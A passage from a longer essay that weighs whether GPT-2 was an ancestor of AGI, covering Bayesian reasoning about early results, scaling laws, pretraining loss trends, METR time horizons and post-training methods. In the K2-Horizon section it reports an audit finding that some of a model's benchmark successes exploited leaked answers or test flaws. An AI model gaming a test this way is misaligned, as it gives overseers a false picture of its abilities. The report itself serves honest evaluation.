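That would have been a reason to keep funding perceptrons in 1969, but not to expect them to succeed. Minsky and Papert reported that the machines worked well on very simple problems and got worse quickly as the problems became harder. This limitation was real and took decades of cheaper computing to overcome. Asking whether a method can be extended can therefore expose a weak first step on the day of the demonstration, but it may also lead us to reject a method that needs another forty years to succeed.

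### How much should a success change our minds?

Probability theory gives a way to say what was wrong with the reasoning in 1954. Suppose that a method "leads to AGI" if AGI, when somebody builds it, descends from that method, which is the ancestry claim. An early result should then change our opinion according to Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(result | the method leads to AGI) / P(result | it does not)

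The prior odds are what we believed before the result, and the posterior odds are what we should believe after it. The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the result was under each view.

For example, suppose a method has a prior probability of 20 percent of leading to AGI, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. If the result was three times as likely from a method that leads to AGI as from one that doesn't, the new odds are 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, or a probability of 0.75/1.75, about 43 percent. The same calculation can be done with 100 equally promising methods, of which 20 lead to AGI. If 60 percent of those 20 and 20 percent of the other 80 produce the result, that is 12 + 16 = 28 methods, and 12 of the 28, or about 43 percent, lead to AGI. The success more than doubled the probability, but the method is still more likely to fail than to lead to AGI.

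The Georgetown team chose its own sentences and wrote dictionary entries to fit them. The demonstration would have gone well whether or not the method could ever handle ordinary Russian, so the probability of success was close to 1 in both cases, and the ratio of the two probabilities was also close to 1. Someone who treats such a result as if the ratio were large commits the first-step fallacy.

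The monkey image has a different problem, which is in the prior odds. No tree reaches the moon, so the prior odds that the monkey will get there by climbing are zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Someone who applies the image to AI has assumed from the start that no result could count as progress.

People can misread failures too. After the ALPAC report, much of the public and many scientists thought machine translation was hopeless, and Hutchins (1996) recalls that for years an interest in it was almost shameful. But the bad translations of the 1960s came from programs with hand-made dictionaries and rules. They were strong evidence against that method and almost none against other kinds of machine translation, because they would have been about as bad whether or not a learning machine could someday do better.

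### GPT-2's prose and GPT-2's French

GPT-2's fluent prose got most of the attention in February 2019, but it should have been expected both by people who thought prediction leads to general intelligence and by people who doubted it. If prediction does lead there, a large predictor will learn to write well before it becomes generally intelligent. GPT-2 would also write well, at least to a reader who was skimming, if it was only an excellent babbler, Robin Hanson's term for someone who picks up which words go together. The unicorn story was also the best of ten attempts. Suppose the probability of prose like this was 90 percent if the method leads to AGI and 75 percent if it doesn't. Seeing the prose should then multiply the odds that the method leads to AGI by 1.2.

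GPT-2's translation is better evidence because nobody had trained the model to translate. Bar-Hillel had called machines that learn by induction "pipe dreams", and on his view the chance of such a result was close to zero. A more moderate skeptic might have given it a 20 percent chance, and someone who expected general abilities to come from prediction might have given it 60 percent. The result would then be three times as likely on the second view as on the first. The test sentences also came from existing collections, so OpenAI could not have picked them to make the model look good, the way Dostert's team picked theirs.

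These ratios are made up for illustration, and what they do to an opinion depends on where it started:

| Probability before | After fluent prose (ratio 1.2) | After untaught translation (ratio 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 3% |
| 20% | 23% | 43% |
| 60% | 64% | 82% |

Two people can therefore agree about everything GPT-2 did, and even about what it was evidence for, and still arrive at probabilities of 3 and 82 percent. Much of the disagreement between Alexander and Marcus may have been of this kind. Neither had formed his prior by looking at GPT-2. Alexander's reasons for optimism came largely from his theory of the brain, and Marcus's doubts came from decades of work on what neural networks do poorly.

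A ratio of 3 may also be too generous. GPT-2's training data included some French next to its English meaning, and its translations were poor, especially into French. A skeptic could reasonably say that a mere pattern matcher had a 40 percent chance of doing that well. That would lower the ratio to 1.5, which raises a prior of 20 percent to only 27 percent. We also can't multiply the ratios for prose and translation as if they were independent, since GPT-2 could translate French into readable English partly because it already wrote readable English.

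### Four questions for a claim of progress

The most useful evidence is whatever would look different if the method were a dead end. The historical cases suggest four places to look.

1. **Does the method keep improving as people put more into it?** The Wrights' fourth flight was much better evidence than their first. In February 2019, GPT-2 had the beginnings of such a record. The full-sized model answered more factual questions correctly than the smallest version did. Whether this would continue was unknown, although later models did go on improving.

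2. **Does it spread to tasks that nobody prepared it for?** The 1954 program could not leave its own sentence patterns, and Deep Blue could not leave chess. GPT-2 made a start on translation and reading comprehension without training for either. This was its best claim to be something new.

3. **Do later systems build on it?** Georgetown's researchers dropped their own coding within months of getting the money to develop it. For GPT-2, nobody could answer this question in 2019. Popularity alone is not enough, either. After 1970, the rule-writers had nearly all of the field's money, journals and graduate programs, and they still got stuck on common sense. Successors count as evidence if they can do things that the original could not.

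4. **Is a known obstacle untouched?** Dostert promised that the machine would eventually translate a sentence in which a woman taxis her plane onto the apron and goes home to do housework. The program he demonstrated could choose between two meanings at most, and only by checking the codes of neighboring words, so it had not begun on the problem of choosing a meaning from the whole situation. GPT-2's known obstacle was common sense, the same one that stopped SHRDLU. It did no better than guessing on the pronoun questions without giveaways.

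That result was the strongest reason in 2019 to doubt that GPT-2 was a step toward AGI. But GPT-2's training text was full of situations that call for common sense, and its failure was measured with a test that anyone could repeat on a larger model. Winograd had deliberately kept common sense out of SHRDLU's world, so making SHRDLU better with blocks would not have brought it closer to common sense.

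## Did the abilities keep growing as the models did?

AI companies have been building successors to GPT-2 for almost eight years, and two measures capture most of their progress. The first is loss, a measure of a model's error in predicting text. It fell as models grew, hardly moved at OpenAI between early 2023 and late 2025, and then dropped quickly in 2026. The second is the length of the software tasks that models can complete, which rose from about two seconds for GPT-2 to about sixteen hours in the spring of 2026. Abilities did keep growing, but not always because the models had become better at predicting text, since some of the largest gains came while the loss was flat.

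### A law for the loss

In January 2020, a team at OpenAI that included the physicist Jared Kaplan published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The researchers had trained transformers of many sizes, the largest about as big as GPT-2, on an enlarged version of GPT-2's training text. For a model with N parameters and as much text and training as it could use, the loss closely followed a formula:

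loss = (N₀ / N)^0.076

Here N₀ is a constant, about 88 trillion. Such formulas are called power laws, and they appear as straight lines on a graph if both axes are logarithmic (Weng, 2026, *Scaling Laws, Carefully*). The team found similar laws for the amount of text and for computing power.

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced that May, had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. The constant cancels out when we compare the two models:

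loss of GPT-3 / loss of GPT-2 = (1/117)^0.076 ≈ 0.70

So the law predicts that a model of GPT-3's size will have a loss about 30 percent lower than a model of GPT-2's size. The predicted loss falls from 3.3 bits per token to 2.3, and the perplexity falls from about 10 to about 5.

GPT-3 was a good test of the scaling law because it was about a hundred times larger than any model the team had used to find the law. OpenAI reported that GPT-3's loss was close to what the law predicted. Fifteen months after GPT-2, there was good evidence that language models would keep getting better at predicting text as they were scaled up.

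The law also showed that improvement would require much larger models. Ten times as many parameters lower the loss by only 16 percent, and halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many.

### What the first law got wrong

Taken literally, the formula implies that a large enough model would have almost no loss, which is impossible on ordinary text. Kaplan's team also gave bad advice about how to use more computing power. For a tenfold increase, they recommended making the model about five times larger but training it on less than twice as much text. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

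In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and training text should grow at the same rate, which works out to about 20 tokens per parameter. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It did better than their earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and used about as much computing power. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* calls the older approach a mistake that the field didn't correct until 2022.

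DeepMind's version of the law has three parts:

loss = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

E is a floor that no model can get below, the second part is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for having too little text. D is the number of training tokens. For a model with GPT-3's parameters and text, DeepMind's constants give a floor of about 2.4 bits per token and penalties of 0.09 for size and 0.36 for text. This suggests that making GPT-3 larger without training it on more text could have lowered its loss by at most 0.09 bits per token. These numbers can't be compared with those from the first law, because the two teams measured loss on different text.

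### How smooth progress can produce sudden gains

The loss fell smoothly, but performance on particular tasks often jumped. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-3, the second-largest version (13 billion parameters) got fewer than one in ten three-digit additions right, while the full model got 80 percent right.

Part of the explanation is that many tests give no credit for an almost correct answer. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a single mistake ruins the answer. The table shows what happens if the loss on each step keeps halving, which is steady progress.

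| Loss per step | Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1/2 bit | 71% | 3% |
| 1/4 bit | 84% | 18% |
| 1/8 bit | 92% | 42% |
| 1/16 bit | 96% | 65% |

If you look only at finished answers, the model appears unable to do the task at all in the first two rows and then appears to learn it suddenly, even though its performance on single steps doesn't change suddenly.

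Sums also make up a very small share of text, so a model can go from guessing at addition to mastering it without visibly changing its average loss. Such a jump can be real and not just an effect of the scoring. For example, the tiny network that learned to add around a clock face changed its method partway through training.

Forecasting a model's loss is therefore not the same as forecasting its abilities. In OpenAI's November 2026 essay on perplexity, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, admits that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

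### Two forecasts from the same curve

Gwern's scaling hypothesis holds that once researchers have a network design that can use more computing power, they can get increasingly general abilities by training larger networks on enough varied data, without further breakthroughs. For this forecast to come true, the loss has to keep falling, and each drop that researchers can afford has to bring useful abilities.

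In *larger language models may disappoint you*, nost accepted that loss would keep falling as models grew, but doubted that their abilities would keep growing too. If most of the remaining gains were in predicting things like rare surnames, loss would keep falling in line with the scaling law while the models became disappointing.

The next few years supported Gwern's view. OpenAI now measures loss on a fixed collection of its own computer code. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99 and GPT-4's was about 0.91. These losses are low because code is more predictable than prose. According to Pachocki, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, while GPT-4 could also make good use of working through a problem in writing before answering it. That ability came with a drop in loss of 0.08 and later proved very valuable.

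GPT-2 and GPT-3 are missing from these figures because they had trained on little code, so how well they predict code would be a poor measure of their general ability. OpenAI's new curve therefore can't simply be joined to the one from 2020.

### The flat years

The improvement then levelled off. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. In a December 2024 talk, Sutskever had already said that pretraining as the field knew it would end, because companies were running out of internet text. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token. When Lee recorded a discussion of the talk that month, in *Nathan Lambert on the rise of "thinking" language models*, one of the hosts said the field had moved on to an era of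 "post-training", meaning everything companies do to a model after pretraining.

Developers also had less reason to pay for larger models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that, for a time, training models to reason gave similar improvements at a tiny fraction of the cost. It quotes Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, who thought pretraining would become worthwhile again once the easy gains from reasoning ran out.

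In December 2026, Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, released figures for four OpenAI models that show how far ability and loss had diverged. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, gives the figures. The ability score combines the results of many tests into one number.

| Model | Loss on code | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
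| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of what it tries. The loss doesn't reflect this gain because it measures only what the model learned before that stage, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

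GPT-4.5 is the most useful row for judging nost's doubt. It was a larger model without the reasoning training of o1 and o3, so comparing it with GPT-4o comes close to showing the effect of a lower loss alone. Its loss was 0.028 lower and its score was 10 points higher, a substantial gain, so the loss still mattered. But o1 gained 15.5 points over GPT-4o at about the same loss, and o3 gained 22 with a loss only 0.002 lower. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 probably also differed in other ways, and one pair is not much evidence.

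### The drop in 2026

OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling much faster in early 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the company's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The slower figure is an average that includes years when the loss barely changed. At 0.022 a year, the loss would fall by 0.088 over four years, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone accounts for about 0.08. OpenAI's curve is better described as an early drop, almost three years of very little change, and then a steep fall.

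The scaling laws would not lead us to expect a steep fall in loss at this point. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power removes a third of the loss remaining above the floor. A model that starts 0.30 above the floor gets to 0.20, then 0.13, then 0.09, so each increase lowers the loss by less. To make the loss fall faster, a company has to add computing power at an increasing rate or find better methods. Pachocki attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a smaller extent to AI systems that helped with the work.

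gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that METR should have considered a duller explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and the model it finished around March 2026 combined two years of ordinary research that had never been used together. Several larger training runs then followed quickly, since the company had plenty of computing power waiting. If so, the steep part of the curve is delayed progress that all arrived at once, and it should level off. The timing fits, and a few months of data can't distinguish a backlog from a lasting change of pace.

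Some of the shape may also come from the measurement. thezvi is concerned that OpenAI changed its list of tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new list packs the same code into fewer tokens, each token is harder to predict on average, so an equally good model gets a higher loss. That would make progress during the flat years look smaller than it was. OpenAI also concedes that it had little code to test on. In at least one comparison from outside the company, Microsoft ran one of its own models on the same code with the same tokens and got 0.819, close to one of OpenAI's mid-2026 models.

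New abilities came with the 2026 drop in loss. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year, and Pachocki writes that groundbreaking results began with a model whose loss was about 0.76. thezvi reasonably doubts that the lower loss was necessarily the cause, because everything else about the models was improving too, including their reinforcement learning. OpenAI could test this by applying its newest reinforcement learning to an older base model and giving it the same problems, but it has not published such an experiment.

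Pachocki expects more surprises when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. The essay also suggests that as the loss approaches its floor, smaller drops will bring larger leaps in ability, which was Gwern's view in 2020.

### Were the models larger, or better made?

According to the scaling hypothesis, abilities grow with model size, data and computing power, but companies were also improving their methods. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that much of the recent growth in abilities came from these improvements, usually called algorithmic progress, and not just from more computing power (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*). He still calls computing power an important foundation of AI research and development. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic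 operations, including some that were the most capable available. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for every token, or about 3 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3. These Claude models therefore used at most about 300 times as much computing power as GPT-3, and some used much less.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the sources of progress by training small models with different combinations of the best public training recipe and the best public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer text made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about a forty-fourth of the computing power to get the same results as in 2019. Most of the gain came from choosing and cleaning the text better, as OpenAI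 had begun to do when it used Reddit's ratings to filter the web for GPT-2.

However, their largest training runs used about 30,000 times less computing power than GPT-3's, and some improvements matter more at larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of the transformer, which was about 6 times as efficient as the design it replaced at 10¹⁵ operations and 28 times as efficient at 10¹⁷. It is hard to separate the gains due to size from those due to method, because a better method may be worth little until somebody can afford to use it on a large model.

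The scaling hypothesis was right that models would keep improving, but it left out some of the causes. Loss kept falling over the long run, and models kept gaining abilities that few people had expected from text prediction. But a company that had only enlarged GPT-2 and trained it on more of the same text would have needed far more computing power to reach the same loss, and it would have missed whatever reinforcement learning added.

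nost's doubt looks best in the flat years, when OpenAI's larger model gained less than its better-trained ones. The steep fall of 2026 counts against it, though not decisively, since the models changed in so many ways at once. People who said in 2024 that pretraining was giving diminishing returns described OpenAI's record accurately. Anyone who concluded that AI was about to stop improving was wrong within months, and anyone who concluded that pretraining had nothing more to give was wrong by early 2026.

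### From two seconds to sixteen hours

The second curve starts with GPT-2. METR wanted to compare models whose abilities were too far apart for any single test, since questions GPT-2 could answer are trivial for later models, and GPT-2 would fail every question on a modern test. So it used the time a skilled person needs for a task as a common scale.

METR timed people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and had each model try the same tasks. It then fitted a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the length of the task:

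P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is how long a person needs to do the task, b describes how quickly the model gets worse as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2, so the model succeeds half the time.

A model with a horizon of one hour and b equal to 1 completes 80 percent of the tasks that take a person 15 minutes, half of those that take an hour, a third of those that take two hours and a fifth of those that take four. It therefore fails at some tasks that a person can do within an hour and completes some that take longer.

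METR combined three sets of tasks to cover such a wide range, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. The longest tasks include research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. The shortest are 66 single steps from a programmer's work, each taking 1 to 30 seconds. In one, the person has to pick out the shell script, a type of small program, from four file names.

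GPT-2's horizon of about two seconds depends almost entirely on those 66 short tasks, because the model could not operate a computer or follow a long set of instructions. The estimate is also uncertain, because success on very short tasks doesn't always show ability. Someone who guessed among the four file names would be right a quarter of the time.

The long-term trend doesn't depend much on GPT-2's exact score. By early 2025, six years after GPT-2, the best models had a horizon of about one hour, or 1,800 times GPT-2's estimated two seconds. That is a little under 11 doublings in 72 months, or one every 6.7 months, close to METR's own estimate of 7 months. If GPT-2's true horizon was four seconds, the doubling time becomes 7.3 months, and if it was one second, 6.1 months.

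Here are METR's estimates for GPT-2 and some later models. Most of the estimates for the later models are from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The one for Claude Opus 4.5 is from AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein, and the one for Claude Mythos is from Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*.

| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
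| GPT-2 | February 2019 | about 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos | spring 2026 | about 16 hours |

GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had a horizon of about six hours, 90 times GPT-4's. The two models had nearly the same loss, so someone tracking only loss would have missed almost all of this improvement.

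The doubling has also sped up. Horizons grew from one hour to sixteen in about 15 months, which is four doublings, or one every three and three-quarter months. *METR Time Horizons* estimates a doubling time of about three and a half months from recent models, which would make horizons ten times longer each year. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, dates the acceleration in METR's data to October 2024 and puts it at a more cautious 40 percent.

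The acceleration may have come from a one-time boost from large-scale reinforcement learning rather than from AI helping to build AI. In late 2026, nostalgebraist, the same blogger as nost, suggested this in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. On a broader ability score, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, when it may have got the same boost a year later. Neither company sped up a second time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures. The fourth allowed a model only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, and companies had not been training their models to work that way.

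### What the time horizon leaves out

METR's tasks mostly involve software and are fairly tidy. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists ways they differ from real work, which METR acknowledges. A computer must be able to score every task, which excludes tasks that require judging what a good result would be. No task requires working with others, and few have penalties for mistakes or limits on resources. Witkin also complains that the human completion times come from a small and biased sample of METR's peers.

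If the people in METR's sample took twice as long as they should have on every task, every horizon would be double its correct value, but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong only if the human times were off by a larger factor on longer tasks.

The tidiness of the tasks is a more serious problem, because models might be improving faster at tidy tasks than at untidy ones. METR has some evidence that automatic scoring overstates what models can do. Its *Notes* describes a check on a different software test, where project maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google about how their staff use AI to argue that horizons for real work are much shorter than METR's. Naam also argues that OpenAI's horizon at an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly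 between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Real work is closer to what most people want to know about, but four months is a short time, and employees may hand over harder jobs as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

One of Marcus's two further objections is that human time is a poor measure of difficulty. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, he and Ernest Davis praise METR's care in building the tasks but call the premise that human time measures difficulty flawed. One task, writing code that matches payments across time zones and currencies, took experts nearly 24 hours on average. But a task can take a long time because it is hard or because there is a lot to do, and a machine that never tires may handle the second kind well without handling the first. GPT-2 wrote in seconds a page that would take a person half an hour, but that would not justify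 giving it a half-hour horizon.

Success half the time is also a low bar, since an employer would not keep a programmer whose work failed that often. METR's time horizons at 80 percent success are much shorter, but they have grown at a similar rate, so reliability has been improving along with task length. Marcus also thinks that much of the recent progress came from tools, such as programs that run and check the model's code, rather than from larger models. The curve measures the whole system, so it can't show whether he is right.

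There are also too few long tasks. A horizon is easiest to estimate when a model passes some tasks and fails others, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed some of the hardest METR had. Its estimated horizon of 12 hours came with a range from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real. Longer tasks would help, but people have to complete them first to set the human times. For 20 month-long tasks, each attempted by three people, that would take five person-years of skilled work. If horizons doubled every three and a half months, they would grow from 16 hours to a working month in about a year.

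## How much of today's AI descends from GPT-2?

Nobody has built anything that most people agree is AGI, so for now we can only check the ancestry claim against the strongest candidates. These leading models still use a network like GPT-2's and do most of their training by predicting the next token, but developers have added a great deal around that core.

### Is it still the same network?

OpenAI keeps the designs of its best models secret, but in August 2025 it released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and inspect. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes them as transformers that build on the designs of GPT-2 and GPT-3. A newer example is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Kimi K3* (Moonshot AI, 2026) ranks it behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest proprietary models of that summer, and ahead of the others the company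 tested.

| | GPT-2 (2019) | gpt-oss-120b (2025) | Kimi K3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 117 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Parameters used for each token | all | 5.1 billion | 104 billion |
| Layers | 48 | 36 | 93 |
| Longest text it can process | 1,024 tokens | 131,072 tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Input | text | text | text, images, video |
| Basic training | next-token prediction | next-token prediction | next-token prediction |

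Raschka's *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss* compares the two OpenAI designs part by part. Several of the changes are minor. For example, GPT-2's training randomly switched off pieces of the network to keep the model from memorizing its data. Most later developers dropped this, probably because their models train on each token only once.

A bigger change is in the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately. GPT-2 has one feed-forward network per layer and uses it for every token. The larger gpt-oss model has 128 per layer, and a small router selects four of them for each token. It can therefore store far more than GPT-2 without a proportional increase in computation.

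Attention has changed since GPT-2 so that long texts need less computation. GPT-2 compares each token with every earlier one, which takes about n²/2 comparisons for a text of n tokens, or roughly half a million for 1,024 tokens and 8.6 billion for 131,072. In every second layer, gpt-oss compares each token only with those in a window of 128, so those layers need about 17 million comparisons instead of 8.6 billion. GPT-3 already alternated between full and limited attention in a similar way.

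Kimi K3 differs even more from GPT-2. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that 69 of its 93 layers use a method called Kimi Delta Attention. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains that these layers keep a fixed-size memory instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones. The other 24 layers still make that full comparison in K3. In K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in November 2026, they select at most 2,048 earlier positions for each token.

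So three quarters of K3's layers no longer perform the operation transformers are best known for. Whether K3 is still a transformer is partly a matter of naming, but its descent is easy to see. It is still a stack of layers that move information between positions and then process each position, and it still outputs probabilities for the next token. Most of the new parts do the same jobs as the old ones, but more efficiently. Raschka suspects that most of the gains since GPT-2 came from better data and training methods rather than major changes to the network.

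### Training after next-token prediction

Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Given "Explain eclipses to a child", GPT-2 might have listed more essay topics, since requests on the web often come in lists. Companies now train models on **instructions**, which are sample requests paired with good replies. This is still next-token prediction, on a special kind of text. They also train on **human preferences**. People compare the model's replies, and reinforcement learning makes the kind they prefer more likely.

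OpenAI did both to GPT-3 in 2022. Raters preferred replies from a version trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (slightly fewer than GPT-2 has), to replies from the original, with 175 billion. The smaller model surely contained less knowledge, but it was better at following instructions.

Companies later expanded **reinforcement learning on checkable problems**. A computer can check whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests, so nobody has to rate the answer. The model tries a problem many times, and training makes the steps of its successful attempts more likely. OpenAI trained gpt-oss this way on problems from coding, mathematics, science and other fields.

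Models trained like this write out their **reasoning** before they answer, which helps because the network does only a limited amount of computing for each token. By writing down intermediate results, a model can do more steps and use what it has already worked out. The larger gpt-oss has three settings for how long it reasons. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, it solved 50 percent of the problems on low, 80 percent on medium and 92.5 percent on high, with the same parameters each time. The smaller gpt-oss still writes one token at a time, as GPT-2 did, but it averages more than 20,000 tokens per AIME problem, about twenty times as much text as GPT-2 could process at once.

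### How much does reinforcement learning add?

Reinforcement learning could teach a model new abilities or make it more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. The more it improves reliability rather than adding new abilities, the more today's abilities come from the kind of training GPT-2 had.

One way to tell is to give the model many tries before reinforcement learning. If it solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is

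1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem on 5 percent of its tries has a 96 percent chance of solving it at least once in 64 tries. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses repeated tries to test a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers picked 29 school-level word problems that the model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, then gave the original model 64 tries at each. It succeeded on 23.5 percent of individual tries and solved all 29 problems at least once. The researchers conclude that short training of this type mainly brings out solutions the model could already produce, while longer training also adds a modest amount of real reasoning ability.

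Being right more often is still a large gain on long tasks, where one mistake can ruin the result. Saying that a model "could already do that" also means little if it gets unlimited tries, because GPT-2 could in principle have produced any proof by luck.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, had much more control over what their models knew. They trained networks with 100 million parameters, close to the size of the smallest GPT-2, only on artificial word problems. Each pretraining problem took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning with problems of different lengths and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

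On problems with up to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved the model's first tries but not its success within 128 tries, so the model had only become more reliable. On longer problems, the model sometimes gained abilities it had lacked. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which it could solve only occasionally, also helped it with problems of 15 to 20, which it had almost never solved. Success within 128 tries rose by up to 42 percent.

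Zhang and colleagues also changed the setting of the problems, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. When the new setting made up none of the pretraining text, or only 0.1 percent, reinforcement learning could not extend the model's skill to it. At 1 percent it could, even though those examples were all of the simplest type. In these small networks, reinforcement learning could build well beyond what pretraining had taught, but only if the pretraining text included enough relevant examples.

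*K2-Horizon* (2026) gives results for a much larger system, a 375-billion-parameter model from the K2 team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The team tested the model at several stages on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that a model must complete by typing commands into a computer.

| Training completed | Jobs done successfully |
|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 37.8% |
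| Reinforcement learning as well | 46.1% |
| Demonstrations as well | 70.2% |

Next-token prediction used most of the computing power and took the model more than halfway to its final score. But the last phase of this training included records of AI systems at work, so web text like GPT-2's would not have been enough. The reinforcement learning did not include tasks related to Terminal-Bench, so those 8 points came from skills learned elsewhere.

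The largest gain came from demonstrations. Some of that gain came from learning the test's format. The test software rejected an average of 3.26 badly formatted replies per attempt after the reinforcement learning, but only 0.11 after the demonstrations. The model also learned to wait when the computer was slow instead of repeatedly trying to interrupt it. An audit found that 4.8 percent of the model's successes exploited leaked answers or other flaws in the test. Counting these as failures lowers the final score to 66.9 percent.

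Training on demonstrations is also next-token prediction, but Kimi K3 and another Chinese model generated most of the demonstrations. Both had been trained with reinforcement learning, so what they learned from rewards reached the new model as text to predict. Credit therefore can't be divided neatly between next-token prediction and reinforcement learning. The pretraining text is also no longer mostly written by people, since the K2 team generated about 10 trillion tokens of it by machine.

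### Images, sound and tools

GPT-2 learned only from text, which is why Bender and Koller could object that it would not recognize a coconut. Developers have since extended its method to images. Newer models convert images into lists of numbers and process these in the same sequence as the words. Moonshot used about 15 trillion mixed visual and text tokens to train K3's predecessor, and *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that learning the two together improved both. Diogenes and Oratis write in *Kimi K3*, a set of study notes, that K3's vision component also learned from scratch by next-token prediction.

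How companies handle sound is less settled. *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*, a Korean article in OhmyNews on recent Chinese models, reports that Alibaba has a spoken interpretation model that understands 60 languages and has an average delay of 2.3 seconds, and that DeepSeek sells speech recognition as a separate tool.

A **tool** is any program the model can call, such as a search engine or a calculator. The model writes a request in a fixed format, other software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Tools raised the larger gpt-oss model's score on the 2025 AIME from 50 to 73 percent on the low reasoning setting, but only from 92.5 to 98 percent on the high setting, so tools and long reasoning partly substitute for each other.

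The benefit of tools also varies greatly between models. OhmyNews reports that on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scores 36.8 percent without tools and Claude Opus 5 scores 56.3 percent. With tools for searching and running code, both score about 64 percent, which closes a gap of almost 20 points.

### Is the surrounding program a different kind of AI?

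A harness is the software that acts on a model's output, and a model in a harness is called an agent. The harness repeatedly gives the model the situation so far, carries out the model's requests, and reports the results back to it. Many harnesses also manage permissions, save notes for long jobs, and run tests before marking a job as done.

On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the harness of Claude Code, its programming agent. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus called Claude Code "neurosymbolic", meaning that it combines neural networks with the hand-written symbols and rules of older AI. He pointed to a central part of the program, 3,167 lines long, that consists largely of if-then rules with 486 branching points. He argued that Anthropic turned to the method he had recommended for 25 years because it could not get the reliable behavior it needed from a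 language model alone.

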